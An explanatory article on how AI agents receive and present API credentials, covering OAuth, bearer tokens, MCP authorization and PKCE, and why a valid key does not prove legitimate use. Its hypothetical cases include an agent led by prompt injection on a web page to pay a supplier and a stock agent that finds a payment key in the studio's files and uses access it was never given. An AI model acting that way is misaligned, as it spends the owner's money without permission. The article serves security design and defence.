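# How AI agents receive, hold and pass on API credentials, and why possession of a key does not prove legitimate use

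## AI agents, tool calls and credentials

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out through a tool, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many of these actions take place on services that belong to someone else, such as a bank's payment system, a file store or a mail account. Programs send requests to a service through its application programming interface (API), and the service normally rejects a request unless it includes a credential, which is data the caller presents to obtain access. The most common credentials are API keys, which are fixed secret strings, and tokens, which are strings that represent a permission somebody has granted.

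Ordinary programs have called services in this way for years. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, treats an agent as another client application, subject to the established rules. According to South, what is new is how the software receives instructions. A conventional application acts on a button press or a submitted form, which leaves a fairly clear record of what the user meant. An agent acts on free text, forwarded email threads, pictures and recordings, and has to work out from them both the task and how far the user's permission extends. The service receives only a request and a credential, and has to decide from those whether to allow the request.

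### The agent loop

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The paper is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A user or another system gives the agent a task. The agent's program sends the model its context, which can include the task, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The model's output selects a tool, the program calls it, and the program can add the result to the context for the next round. The loop runs until the model or the program's logic ends it, and the agent may then report back. The loop can also start without a user, for instance when a scheduled job triggers it.

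Suppose the owner of a design studio sends her agent a scanned invoice from a printing firm, with the message "pay this and file the receipt". The agent has one tool for making payments through the studio's payment service and another for saving files in the studio's document store. The job takes at least two rounds of tool calls, because the agent can't file the receipt until the payment has gone through.

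A tool is often a thin wrapper around an existing API, with a description of what the tool does and which inputs it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how a developer defines a function with a JSON schema, a machine-readable list of fields and their types. The model receives that definition along with the user's message.

### One tool call from start to finish

The model cannot pay anybody. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured request, and other code performs the operation. For the invoice, the structured request might look like this:

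```json
{"id": "call_01",
 "name": "make_payment",
 "input": {"payee": "Northgate Print Ltd", "amount": "1840.00",
           "currency": "GBP", "reference": "INV-2071"}}
```

The payee, the amount and the reference come from the model's reading of the scan. The program uses the name to find the right tool and, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains, keeps the identifier so that it can match the result to the request later. It then builds an HTTP request, the same kind of message that a browser sends to a website, and adds the credential:

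```http
POST /v1/payments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM
Content-Type: application/json

{"payee": "Northgate Print Ltd", "amount": "1840.00",
 "currency": "GBP", "reference": "INV-2071"}
```

The third line contains the credential, which here is a sample token from the bearer token standard. The model did not need to write that line or receive the token, because the program can fetch the token from storage and insert it after the model has finished. The payment service checks the token, makes the payment and returns a payment number with a link to a receipt. The program passes this result to the model under the identifier "call_01".

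In the next round the model writes a request to save the receipt. The program turns this request into a second HTTP request, to a different host and with a different token. Once the document store confirms that it has the file, the model writes a short reply to the studio's owner and the loop ends.

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines what that party may do. For an agent, South defines the authorization question as whether this agent may perform this action, for this person or organisation, at this time. Authentication answers only the "who" part of that question.

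When an agent acts for a user, both the agent's software and the user must be authenticated. The software has to show that it is the program it claims to be, and the user has to log in and indicate which permissions she wants to grant. One check can succeed without the other. For example, a payment service might correctly identify the user's account but be unable to tell which program is making the request.

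Web terminology blurs the distinction between authentication and authorization. The header that carries the credential is called "Authorization" even where its main use is to identify the caller. A service that receives no credential, or an invalid one, returns status code 401, "Unauthorized", which mostly means that authentication failed. If the credential is valid but does not cover the request, the service usually returns 403, "Forbidden".

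### API keys and bearer tokens

An API key, the simplest credential in common use, is a string that a service generates for a customer's account or project. The service treats any request that contains the key as coming from that customer. The key usually stays the same for a long time.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. They object that the keys are not cryptographically bound to their holders, convey no identity, tend to remain valid for a long time and are awkward to replace. A key does point to an account, but it doesn't show who is using it. The studio's key identifies whose money the payment service should move, but the string is the same whether the agent, the bookkeeper's spreadsheet or a stranger's laptop sends it. The draft is a work in progress and doesn't require anyone to give up API keys, but its description of them is hard to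 dispute.

The word "Bearer" in the payment request means that the credential is a bearer token. In RFC 6750, part of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Jones and Hardt (2012) define this as a security token that any party in possession of it can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". A banknote works the same way. The bearer does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key. Jones and Hardt add that their request format suits bearer tokens from any source, so an API key can be sent in the same header. By their definition, an ordinary API key is also a bearer credential.

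Security therefore depends mostly on keeping tokens from unintended parties, which Jones and Hardt name as the primary security consideration. To that end, they say that clients must encrypt the connection and verify that they are connected to the right server. Clients should also keep tokens out of web addresses, because browsers and servers record addresses in histories and logs.

### OAuth and the user's password

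OAuth is the standard framework through which an application obtains a token to act for a user. It replaced the practice of giving the application the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the core specification known as RFC 6749, lists the problems with that practice. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and services had to keep supporting passwords despite their weaknesses. The application gained overly broad access, which the user could not limit to a period or to part of her data. She could revoke one application's access only by changing her password, which revoked access for all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

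An agent given the studio owner's banking password to pay one printer could also read every statement and pay anyone.

OAuth separates the application from the user and gives it a credential of its own. Hardt defines four roles, which map onto the invoice example as follows:

- The resource owner grants access. Here she is the user, the studio's owner.
- The client is the application that makes requests on her behalf. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in this role. In practice that means the surrounding program, which obtains the token and sends the requests.
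- The authorization server issues tokens after it has authenticated the user and obtained her approval.
- The resource server holds whatever the client wants to reach and accepts tokens in exchange for access. Here there are two such services, the payment service and the document store.

Hardt's example is a printing service that needs photographs from a user's account at a photo-sharing site. The user logs in at an authorization server that the photo site trusts, which then issues the printing service a token. The printing service never sees the user's password. The studio's agent would get its payment token in much the same way. An agent acting on its own behalf, rather than a user's, can also get tokens by identifying itself to the authorization server.

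The client receives an access token, a string that represents a particular scope (the kinds of action it permits), a lifetime and other limits. Jones and Hardt recommend a lifetime of an hour or less so that a leaked token soon expires. The token in their sample authorization server response lasts 3,600 seconds.

The same response contains a refresh token, which the client uses to get a new access token when the old one expires, without asking the user again. The new token can have the same scope or a narrower one. The client sends a refresh token only to the authorization server, never to a service. Hardt describes refresh tokens as typically long-lasting and requires the authorization server to keep each one bound to the client that received it. An access token's short life limits the damage if only that token leaks. Someone who also takes the refresh token may be able to keep access for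 much longer, particularly if the client has no credential of its own that the authorization server could demand.

### What the service checks

The payment service must check the token in a payment request before it moves any money. Hardt requires the service to validate the token and confirm that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. Jones and Hardt add a check of the audience, which is the service or services for which the authorization server issued the token.

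| Check | What the service establishes | How the invoice payment could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The token is genuine and unaltered, and nobody has revoked it | The owner withdrew the agent's access yesterday |
| Expiry | The token's lifetime has not run out | The agent waited two hours for a reply and then used a one-hour token |
| Scope | The token permits this kind of action | The token allows the agent to read past payments but not to make new ones |
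| Audience | The authorization server meant the token for this service | The program sent the document store's token by mistake |

The audience check matters because one authorization server can issue tokens for many services. Without the check, a malicious document store could take the token it receives from the agent and try to use it at the payment service. Jones and Hardt call this attack "token redirect".

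Services find the answers in one of two ways. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, signed sets of labelled fields that the service can verify and read by itself. For the payment, the fields might be:

```json
{"client_id": "studio-agent",
 "sub": "studio-owner",
 "aud": "https://api.payments.example",
 "scope": "payments:create",
 "exp": 1791385200}
```

The "client_id" field identifies the agent, "sub" (subject) the user, and "aud" the audience, while "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. In the other design, the token is an opaque string, and the service sends it to the authorization server to find out what it stands for. The standards call this lookup introspection.

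If a token is invalid or expired, the service returns a 401, and the client may try again with a new token. If the token's scope is insufficient, the service should return a 403 and can state which scope the request needs. Otherwise, the service fulfills the request.

All four of these checks concern the token, and none compares the payment with the invoice. The "client_id" field records which client the authorization server dealt with, but Hardt acknowledges that the core specification gives a service no way to ensure that the client presenting a token is the one that received it.

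### The Model Context Protocol

So far the studio's agent has needed custom code for each service. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that the standard was needed because every new data source had required its own implementation. Under MCP, a tool's provider runs an MCP server, and the AI application contains an MCP client that can talk to any such server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the development kits above 400 million, which shows wide uptake among developers but doesn't measure how many agents are running.

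If the payment company runs an MCP server, the agent's program sends it a "tools/call" request with the name of the tool and the arguments that the model chose. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions, so each request now carries its own description of the client (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the maintainers' sample, that description is the name "my-app" and the version number "1.0". The client supplies these details itself, so they don't prove its identity, and the proof has to come from elsewhere.

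MCP began without authentication, according to South, and its developers added it after feedback from users. Authorization is still optional in the current specification, as set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). When an MCP server reached over HTTP uses authorization, it acts as an OAuth resource server and the MCP client acts as an OAuth client. The client must send its access token with every request, and the server must refuse any token that the authorization server did not issue for that MCP server. A server that runs on the user's machine and exchanges data directly with the agent's program should instead take its credentials from the environment, the settings that a program receives when it starts.

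An MCP server often just gives agents access to another service. The agent's token for the payment company's MCP server is not meant for the payment system behind it, and the specification forbids the server to pass the token on. The server therefore needs another credential for the payment system. In October 2025, South noted that MCP had not yet fully standardised how a server should authenticate to such a service on the agent's behalf.

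## What a valid credential proves, and what is inferred from it

When the payment service accepts the agent's request and sends £1,840 to the printing firm, it has established only that the string presented as a credential is valid. People who rely on that result usually infer that the studio's agent sent the request, that the owner had authorised the agent, that she wanted this firm to have this sum, and that she will take responsibility for the payment. These inferences are mostly right, and services could hardly operate if they weren't, but each can be false even when the credential is valid.

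### Five claims behind one accepted request

The inference from possession of a credential to legitimate use consists of five claims:

1. The credential is genuine and in force.
2. The party presenting the credential is the party that received it from the issuer.
3. That party acts under a grant from the user.
4. The user wants this request, and it falls within the purpose of the grant.
5. Someone entitled to permit the request stands behind it and answers for it.

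The service checks only claim 1. The scope check comes closest to examining the request itself, but it would allow a payment to anyone, because "payments:create" doesn't specify a payee. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI agents, likewise describes OAuth as checking whether a presented credential is valid for a scope.

The "sub" and "client_id" fields in an OAuth token, which an API key lacks, are some evidence of a past grant. They don't show who is presenting the token now, whether the owner has changed her mind without revoking it, or whether she would approve of the current payee.

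Newer kinds of digital identity still leave much to be inferred. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, decentralised identifiers, a web standard for identities that no single platform controls, do not by themselves verify legal authority to act, nor do they ensure that nobody has modified an agent since it received its credentials. The paper names one exception among current approaches, the Agent Payments Protocol, under which the user signs a mandate and the agent presents it with the payment. A service that demands such a mandate can check something beyond claim 1, but most services demand a key or a token instead.

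In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the question should be whether the right party has authorised this specific action, rather than whether the agent holds a credential. Their question is close to South's.

### The same request from five senders

Suppose the studio uses a single API key for its payment service, and this request arrives:

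```http
POST /v1/payments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer studio-key-58d1
Content-Type: application/json

{"payee": "Calder Paper Ltd", "amount": "950.00",
 "currency": "GBP", "reference": "CP-310"}
```

On an ordinary day the owner's agent sends it to pay a paper merchant's bill. Five other senders could produce the same text, character for character:

- A thief who owns Calder Paper has copied the key from a leaked log file and is paying himself.
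- The studio's bookkeeper has the key because she pays the suppliers. Calder belongs to her brother and has delivered nothing.
- The studio's own agent, while comparing paper prices, reads a web page with a sentence telling it to settle CP-310 before ordering. It treats the sentence as an instruction, which makes this a case of prompt injection.
- Another of the owner's agents manages the stock, and nobody has given it access to payments. It learns that Calder has put the studio's account on hold, searches the studio's files for a way round the problem, finds the key and pays the balance.
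- A freelancer once set up an agent to pay Calder every month. He has left, the studio has changed merchants, and nobody there knows that the agent is still running.

The service makes the payment in every case.

| Sender | 1. In force | 2. Rightful holder | 3. Grant from the user | 4. Wanted, and within its purpose | 5. Someone permits it and answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Yes | No | No | No | No |
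| Dishonest bookkeeper | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The studio can hold her to account, but nobody permitted the payment |
| Agent misled by a web page | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The owner runs the agent but did not permit the payment |
| Agent with a found key | Yes | No | Not for payments | Perhaps the result, but not the means | The owner runs the agent but did not permit the payment |
| Agent whose operator has left | Yes | Yes | It has lapsed | No | No |

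Because the claims fail in different combinations, no single fix works for all five senders. Replacing the key would shut out the thief and the forgotten agent, but not the bookkeeper or the studio's payment agent, because the owner would give them the new key for their ordinary jobs. Proof of possession, a signature showing that the presenter controls a private key tied to the token, would stop a thief who had only copied the token but would still let the bookkeeper's payment through.

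A service can see more than the text of a request. A payment from an unfamiliar network in the middle of the night might prompt a query that could catch the thief, but the other four might all be using the studio's own machines. Behavioural signals can also make legitimate use look suspicious. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes a December 2025 case involving the Doubao AI Phone, which has an agent built into its system software. Users had asked the agent to grab tickets and flash-sale goods, and it simulated taps on the screen faster than any person could make them. Platforms such as WeChat and Alipay reportedly took the users for bots and froze many of their accounts.

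### What made the inference reasonable, and what agents change

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives the example of Clara, an employee who logs in to the messaging service Slack. Slack verifies only her token, which is enough because of facts about Clara that the token doesn't contain. If somebody steals her laptop, she will probably notice, and the IT department can revoke that one token. She knows from her job what the access is for. When she sends a message or approves a payment, she has usually decided to do so first, and her employer can ask her why afterwards.

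A fixed program lacks Clara's judgement but mostly doesn't need it. A payroll program pays the staff at the end of the month because a developer wrote it to do that and somebody at the company approved it. A reviewer can read the code and see which payments it will request. The program's purpose is settled before it receives its key, so as long as nobody alters the code, possession of the key is decent evidence that the company wants the payment.

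An agent, by contrast, chooses its actions at run time. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They write that workload identity, which uses short-lived certificates to identify a running process, similarly authenticates "the container and not the content". Somebody reviewing the studio's agent could list its tools but not the payments it will make with them.

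Some of the text that determines how an agent uses its credential comes from strangers. A payroll program treats an employee's name as a name, whatever words it contains. A language model has no built-in division between instructions and data. David C explained this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025. The model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far. His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. An agent that follows that line is using the recruiter's access on the applicant's behalf, though the credential is unchanged.

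Copying agents undermines claim 2. According to Otsuka and colleagues, one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. If they all use one key, "the party that received it" no longer identifies a single sender. The report cites figures from another publication: 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Because these figures are second-hand, I would put less weight on the exact shares than on the practice of sharing keys.

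Finally, an agent may run unattended, with nobody to notice an odd payment before it goes out. Its key can also keep working after the grant has ended and the person responsible has left, as in the example of the freelancer's agent.

Operators can copy ordinary programs too, or forget them on a server for years. But unlike a forgotten payroll script, which repeats the payments someone wrote into it, a forgotten agent can initiate new ones.

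*How to Count AIs* argues that courts need not settle which AI acted, because responsibility can follow possession of keys. Under its proposal, a legal entity called an A-corp, with a human principal behind it, signs every action with a key or token, so investigators can trace a token back through the chain of delegation to the A-corp and the human. This is a sensible way to decide who pays, and it would settle part of claim 5 by rule, but it wouldn't make the other claims true. Investigators who traced the thief's payment through the key would reach the studio's owner, who neither made the payment nor wanted it.

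### Stolen keys and insiders are old problems

A security engineer might find little here that is new. Thieves stole passwords, bookkeepers cheated their employers, and companies failed to close former employees' accounts long before there were AI agents. A misled agent resembles a clerk who pays a forged invoice. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that no individual principle in their review is new. Giving each party only the access it needs and checking every access at the point of use are long-established rules.

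I think the objection is right about the principles but weaker on the safeguards. Employers control insiders largely through deterrence and through colleagues who notice things. The bookkeeper risks dismissal and prosecution, and a clerk with a strange invoice can ring the owner. An agent has no job to lose, and it stops to ask only if somebody built it to or the model happens to. A fraudster also has to deceive each clerk separately, while a web page that misleads one copy of an agent will probably mislead many others.

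Surapani and colleagues point out that with tool-using agents, the actor that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. The dishonest bookkeeper both chose the payment and used the key, so an investigator who finds out who used the key has found the culprit. With the misled agent, tracing the key's use leads to the studio's program and its owner, but not to the person who wrote the web page, who never touched the key.

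### Hardy's compiler and ambient authority

Security researchers know this arrangement as the confused deputy problem. The name comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), who tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It went as follows:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the machine, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
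2. The staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
4. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information.
5. A user who had come to know that name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output.
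6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found the licence and allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The licence was genuine and the compiler was its rightful holder, but the staff had granted it so that the compiler could write statistics. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It was supposed to write statistics on its own authority and debugging output on the user's, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority it was using.

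Having the compiler refuse certain files doesn't work well. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the directory hadn't been named when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have good reason to send output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but other files were sensitive too. Hardy insists that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. The staff eventually provided a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, and under the user's authority the request for BILL would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files.

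*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the underlying condition "ambient authority", which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a door that has no key and opens if the person in front of it is judged worthy. For example, a program on a Unix system names the file to open but presents no credential with the request, and existing permissions determine whether the request succeeds.

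Whether an API key counts as ambient authority depends on whether one considers the HTTP request or the model's choices. In the request, the authority is not ambient, because the agent's program selects the key and puts it in the header. The model takes no part in that step. It names a payee, and the program attaches the same key whether the name came from the owner or from a web page, so for the model's choices the authority is as ambient as the compiler's licence. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, calls today's agent credentials "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets".

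An agent may be even easier to confuse than the compiler. David C argues that engineers can mitigate a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". The compiler's programmers knew which part of their code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could have given each part the right authority. A model receives the owner's message and the web page in a single stream of text, with no equivalent place to attach separate authority to each. David C therefore recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the whole system can do.

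### Whether possession ought to be authority

Researchers in one tradition would reject the five claims as a starting point. They hold that possession should confer authority, and that a system is badly designed if it also checks the holder's identity.

The disagreement goes back to two ways of recording permissions. An access control list belongs to a resource and names the parties that may use it. A capability belongs to the program that uses the resource, and it both identifies the resource and gives permission to use it. *Early Capability Architectures*, a historical account, traces the word to a 1966 design by Dennis and Van Horn of MIT. In it, each running program has a list of capabilities and uses one by giving its position in the list. MIT later ran a system based on this design on a small computer, the PDP-1. Only the operating system could alter the list, so a program could not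 invent an entry for itself.

Capabilities solve the compiler's problem. The compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user passes it another for the debugging file. A user who has no capability for BILL cannot pass one. The compiler needs no rule about SYSX, and nobody checks an identity. Miller and colleagues explain that access lists cannot match this because they separate a file's name from the permission to use it, so a name supplied by one party can be combined with a permission that belongs to another. Hardy adds that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, though he was describing his own company's work.

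On this view, the studio's mistake was to give its agent a key that can pay anyone. If the agent had held a credential for one payment to one merchant, the web page would have had much less to exploit. I think that's right, and good practical advice. But even with a narrower credential, possession would not show that its use was legitimate.

A credential can give its holder the authority to act without making the act legitimate. Miller and colleagues define authority as a subject's ability to access a resource, which describes what the holder can do. In their simplified retelling of the compiler story, the compiler is entitled to write to BILL but does so "for the wrong purpose". They accept that separate keys help only if the program uses each key for its own purpose, as if the keys were labelled. A model that can mistake a web page for its user can presumably also confuse what each key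 is for. Even if an agent's credential covers exactly one payment of £950 to Calder, the agent can still make that payment when the paper it was meant to buy has not arrived.

An API key is also not a capability in the full sense. Miller and colleagues distinguish object capabilities, which a program can pass only to parties it already has access to, from the popular picture of capabilities as keys, which the holder can copy and give to anyone. An API key resembles the popular picture, except that someone can also take it without the holder's consent.

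In 1984, Boebert argued against capability systems by describing a program that writes a capability into shared memory, where another program that was never supposed to have it reads it. Miller and colleagues reply that this fails in most capability systems because they keep capabilities apart from ordinary data. It does work with an API key, which is ordinary data. A program can write the key to a log, a chat message or a settings file, and anyone who reads the text then has the key.

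### The trust-authorization mismatch

Shi and colleagues call the gap between authority and legitimacy the trust-authorization mismatch. Many systems check an agent's permissions once, when it authenticates, and don't change them afterwards. But how far the agent can be trusted with those permissions changes with what it reads. The same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links.

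The survey divides an agent's work into three stages: belief, intention and permission. Belief is the agent's picture of the situation, formed from the user's words, retrieved documents and tool results. Intention is the plan it derives from that picture. Permission is what the system then allows. The misled agent believes that the studio owes Calder £950 and intends to pay it. A permission check covers only the last stage, and the agent does have permission to make the payment.

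In place of the fixed check, Shi and colleagues propose a ratio of trust to risk:

```text
safety margin = (trust in belief × trust in intention) / risk of the action
```

Trust in a belief depends on where the information came from, how certain the model is and whether it reaches the same answer consistently. Risk is the highest of three scores: confidentiality, irreversibility and the extent of possible damage. The system carries out the action if the margin of trust over risk is high, asks the user if it is moderate, and refuses if it is low.

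In one example, an advertisement contains hidden text telling a phone's agent to transfer money. The ordinary checks pass because the agent is allowed to read the screen and open the banking app. The scheme sets trust in the belief at 0.09, trust in the intention at 0.3 and the risk at 1.0. This gives a margin of 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5, so the phone warns the user and asks for confirmation.

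These values were chosen for the example, so it illustrates the scheme without testing it. The threshold is also impossible to meet if trust scores cannot exceed 1. At a risk of 1.0, the margin could then be at most 1, and no transfer could reach 1.5. The phone would also interrupt a payment that its owner had asked for aloud. The analysis of the frozen accounts has the same problem, because with a risk of 0.9 even perfect trust would give a margin of only about 1.11, below the threshold of 1.2.

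Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate its permissions. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and performs a forbidden deletion only if that program eventually stops. A method that could always predict the violation could also determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. The proof is a good reason not to expect anyone to certify arbitrary agents in advance. It's a weaker argument against fixed permissions, because a system can still refuse the deletion when the agent requests it.

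According to the paper's count of the literature, defences concentrate on belief and intention and neglect permission. This count is best treated as rough, because the paper gives the size of its collection as more than 200 papers in one place, 87 in another and 81 in a third.

I find the survey persuasive as an account of claim 4, even where its numbers aren't. It is much less useful for the cases of the thief and the absent operator, because it starts from an agent that holds its permissions properly. Its approach also requires information that the payment service doesn't have. The operator's software might have a record that the instruction to pay Calder came from a web page, but the service receives only the payment request and the key. To use a trust score, the service would have to accept one from the party whose request it is supposed to check.

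## How agents are given credentials

What a service can infer from a credential depends partly on how the agent came by it. A key that the studio's owner copied from a settings page points only to the studio's account. A token that she approved for a named program is also some evidence for claims 2 and 3, that the presenter received the credential from the issuer and acts under her grant. Agents get credentials by five main routes:

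| Route | What the credential identifies | How long it usually lasts | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | An account or project | Until somebody replaces or deletes it | Whoever created the key |
| Browser session | The user | Until she logs out or the site ends the session | The user, by logging in, though the site may not know about the agent |
| OAuth with consent | The user and the client program | About an hour, or longer with a refresh token | The user, on a consent page |
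| Client credentials grant | The client program | About an hour, after which the client can request another | An administrator who registered the client |
| Workload identity | A running program | Minutes or hours, with automatic renewal | The platform's operator, through rules about which programs qualify |

### A key in a settings file

The owner logs in to her dashboard on the payment company's website and generates a key. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes the same procedure for companies that sell access to language models. These companies use the key to monitor usage and bill the customer. The key identifies only the account, although according to the guide it "identifies you as the authorized user".

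She then copies the key into the settings of the program that runs her agent. If the payment tool is an MCP server on her own machine, the entry might look like this:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
   "payments": {
     "command": "payments-mcp",
     "env": {"PAYMENTS_API_KEY": "studio-key-58d1"}}}}
```

The program starts the tool and passes it the key as an environment variable. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that most Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers receive their credentials this way or as command-line arguments, often from a configuration file that the AI application manages. The protocol's rule that local servers take their credentials from the environment encourages this practice, though the variable could hold a short-lived token instead.

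Creating the key took one click, and the payment company didn't ask which program would use it or why. The guide recommends a separate key for each project so the customer can track costs. A separate key for each agent also lets the owner delete one agent's key without disabling the bookkeeper's spreadsheet.

### The user's logged-in browser

Some agents need no key because they operate the user's browser. When the user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser attaches to every later request to that site. The browser also attaches the cookie to requests the agent makes by clicking and typing.

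This is impersonation in the technical sense, since the site treats the agent's requests as the owner's. She may have approved the agent in the agent's settings, but the site has no record of that approval and no scope to check. The agent can do whatever she can do while logged in, unless the site requires a fresh confirmation for sensitive actions, as many banks do for payments. The session may end after a few minutes of inactivity at a bank or last for weeks at a shop.

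Agents use this route because many websites have no API for the task, or none open to ordinary customers. A site that wants to treat agents differently has to recognise them by their behaviour, as WeChat and Alipay apparently did with the Doubao phone.

### OAuth with the user's consent: finding the authorization server

With OAuth, the user can approve a particular program instead of lending it her browser session. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out its version of this procedure in its specification of 28 July 2026. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes that specification as current as of September 2026. The draft of the next revision on MCP's official site keeps the same flow and the same rule for local servers.

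Suppose the payment company runs its MCP server on the internet, and the studio's agent connects to it for the first time. The agent's program, which contains the MCP client, sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and indicates where to find out more:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.payments.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
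  scope="payments:create"
```

According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the client next fetches the document at the address in the refusal, or tries standard locations on the MCP server if the refusal contained no address. This document must name at least one authorization server. The client then fetches a second document from the authorization server, which lists its supported features and the addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens.

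Each authorization server has an identifier called its issuer. The client uses the issuer to build the second document's address, then must check that the document contains the identical issuer. For example, it must reject a document from "attacker.example" that lists "honest.example" as the issuer.

This check stops one authorization server from posing as another, but it doesn't show that the owner meant to connect to this MCP server. The MCP server supplied the address where she will log in, so she still has to recognise the login page.

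### Identifying the client

The authorization server now needs to know which program is asking, so that it can display a name to the owner and send its answer to the right place. In conventional OAuth, a developer registers the program with the authorization server beforehand. MCP can't rely on that, because any client may encounter any server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives the client an order of preference:

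1. Use an existing registration with this authorization server.
2. Identify itself with a client ID metadata document.
3. Register itself automatically, which the standards call dynamic client registration.
4. Ask the user to enter the registration details.

A client ID metadata document is a public file in which the program's developer describes the program. The file's web address serves as the client's identifier. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, define the mechanism, which is itself still an IETF draft. For the studio's agent, the file might contain:

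```json
{"client_id": "https://studio-agent.example/oauth/client.json",
 "client_name": "Studio Agent",
 "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
 "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
 "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"}
```

The authorization server fetches the file and checks that "client_id" exactly matches the file's address. It also checks that the client asked for the reply to be sent to one of the addresses listed under "redirect_uris". A stranger can't publish a file on the developer's website, so there is some reason to trust the name.

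A metadata document is weak evidence of identity for a program on the user's own machine. The address 127.0.0.1 always means "this computer", so another program there could present the same identifier and receive the reply at the same address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that metadata documents alone cannot prevent this. It requires authorization servers to show the user the host name of the reply address, and recommends an extra warning when a client's only reply addresses are local.

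The value "none" in the example means that the client does not prove its identity when it requests a token, so the "client_id" field in the resulting token is closer to a claim than to proof. A client can provide better evidence by signing the request with a private key, but a program on the user's computer has difficulty keeping a key secret.

The Model Context Protocol has deprecated dynamic registration, in which a client sends a description of itself and immediately receives an identifier. Servers may keep it for compatibility with older software, and many probably will. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,118 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth advertised it. The researchers could test 119 of those 1,118 from start to finish, and 96.6% of the tested servers had at least one flaw connected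 with dynamic registration. The 119 aren't a random sample of OAuth servers, because the researchers selected for dynamic registration.

### Consent, PKCE and the token

The client next prepares a protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It generates a long random string, the code verifier, and computes a hash of it, the code challenge:

```text
code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier))
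```

Computing the challenge from the verifier is easy, but working backwards is infeasible. The client keeps the verifier and opens the owner's browser at the authorization server with the challenge in the address:

```text
https://auth.payments.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fstudio-agent.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A3000%2Fcallback
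  &scope=payments%3Acreate
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.payments.example
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The owner logs in and sees a request to let "Studio Agent" make payments. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the client's reply address with an authorization code and, normally, its own issuer identifier. The client compares that identifier with the one it recorded earlier and must stop if they differ. Without this check, a malicious authorization server could get the client to send it a code issued by an honest server.

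The client then sends the code and the verifier directly to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. A program that intercepts the code can't redeem it without the verifier. If the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE, the client must refuse to continue.

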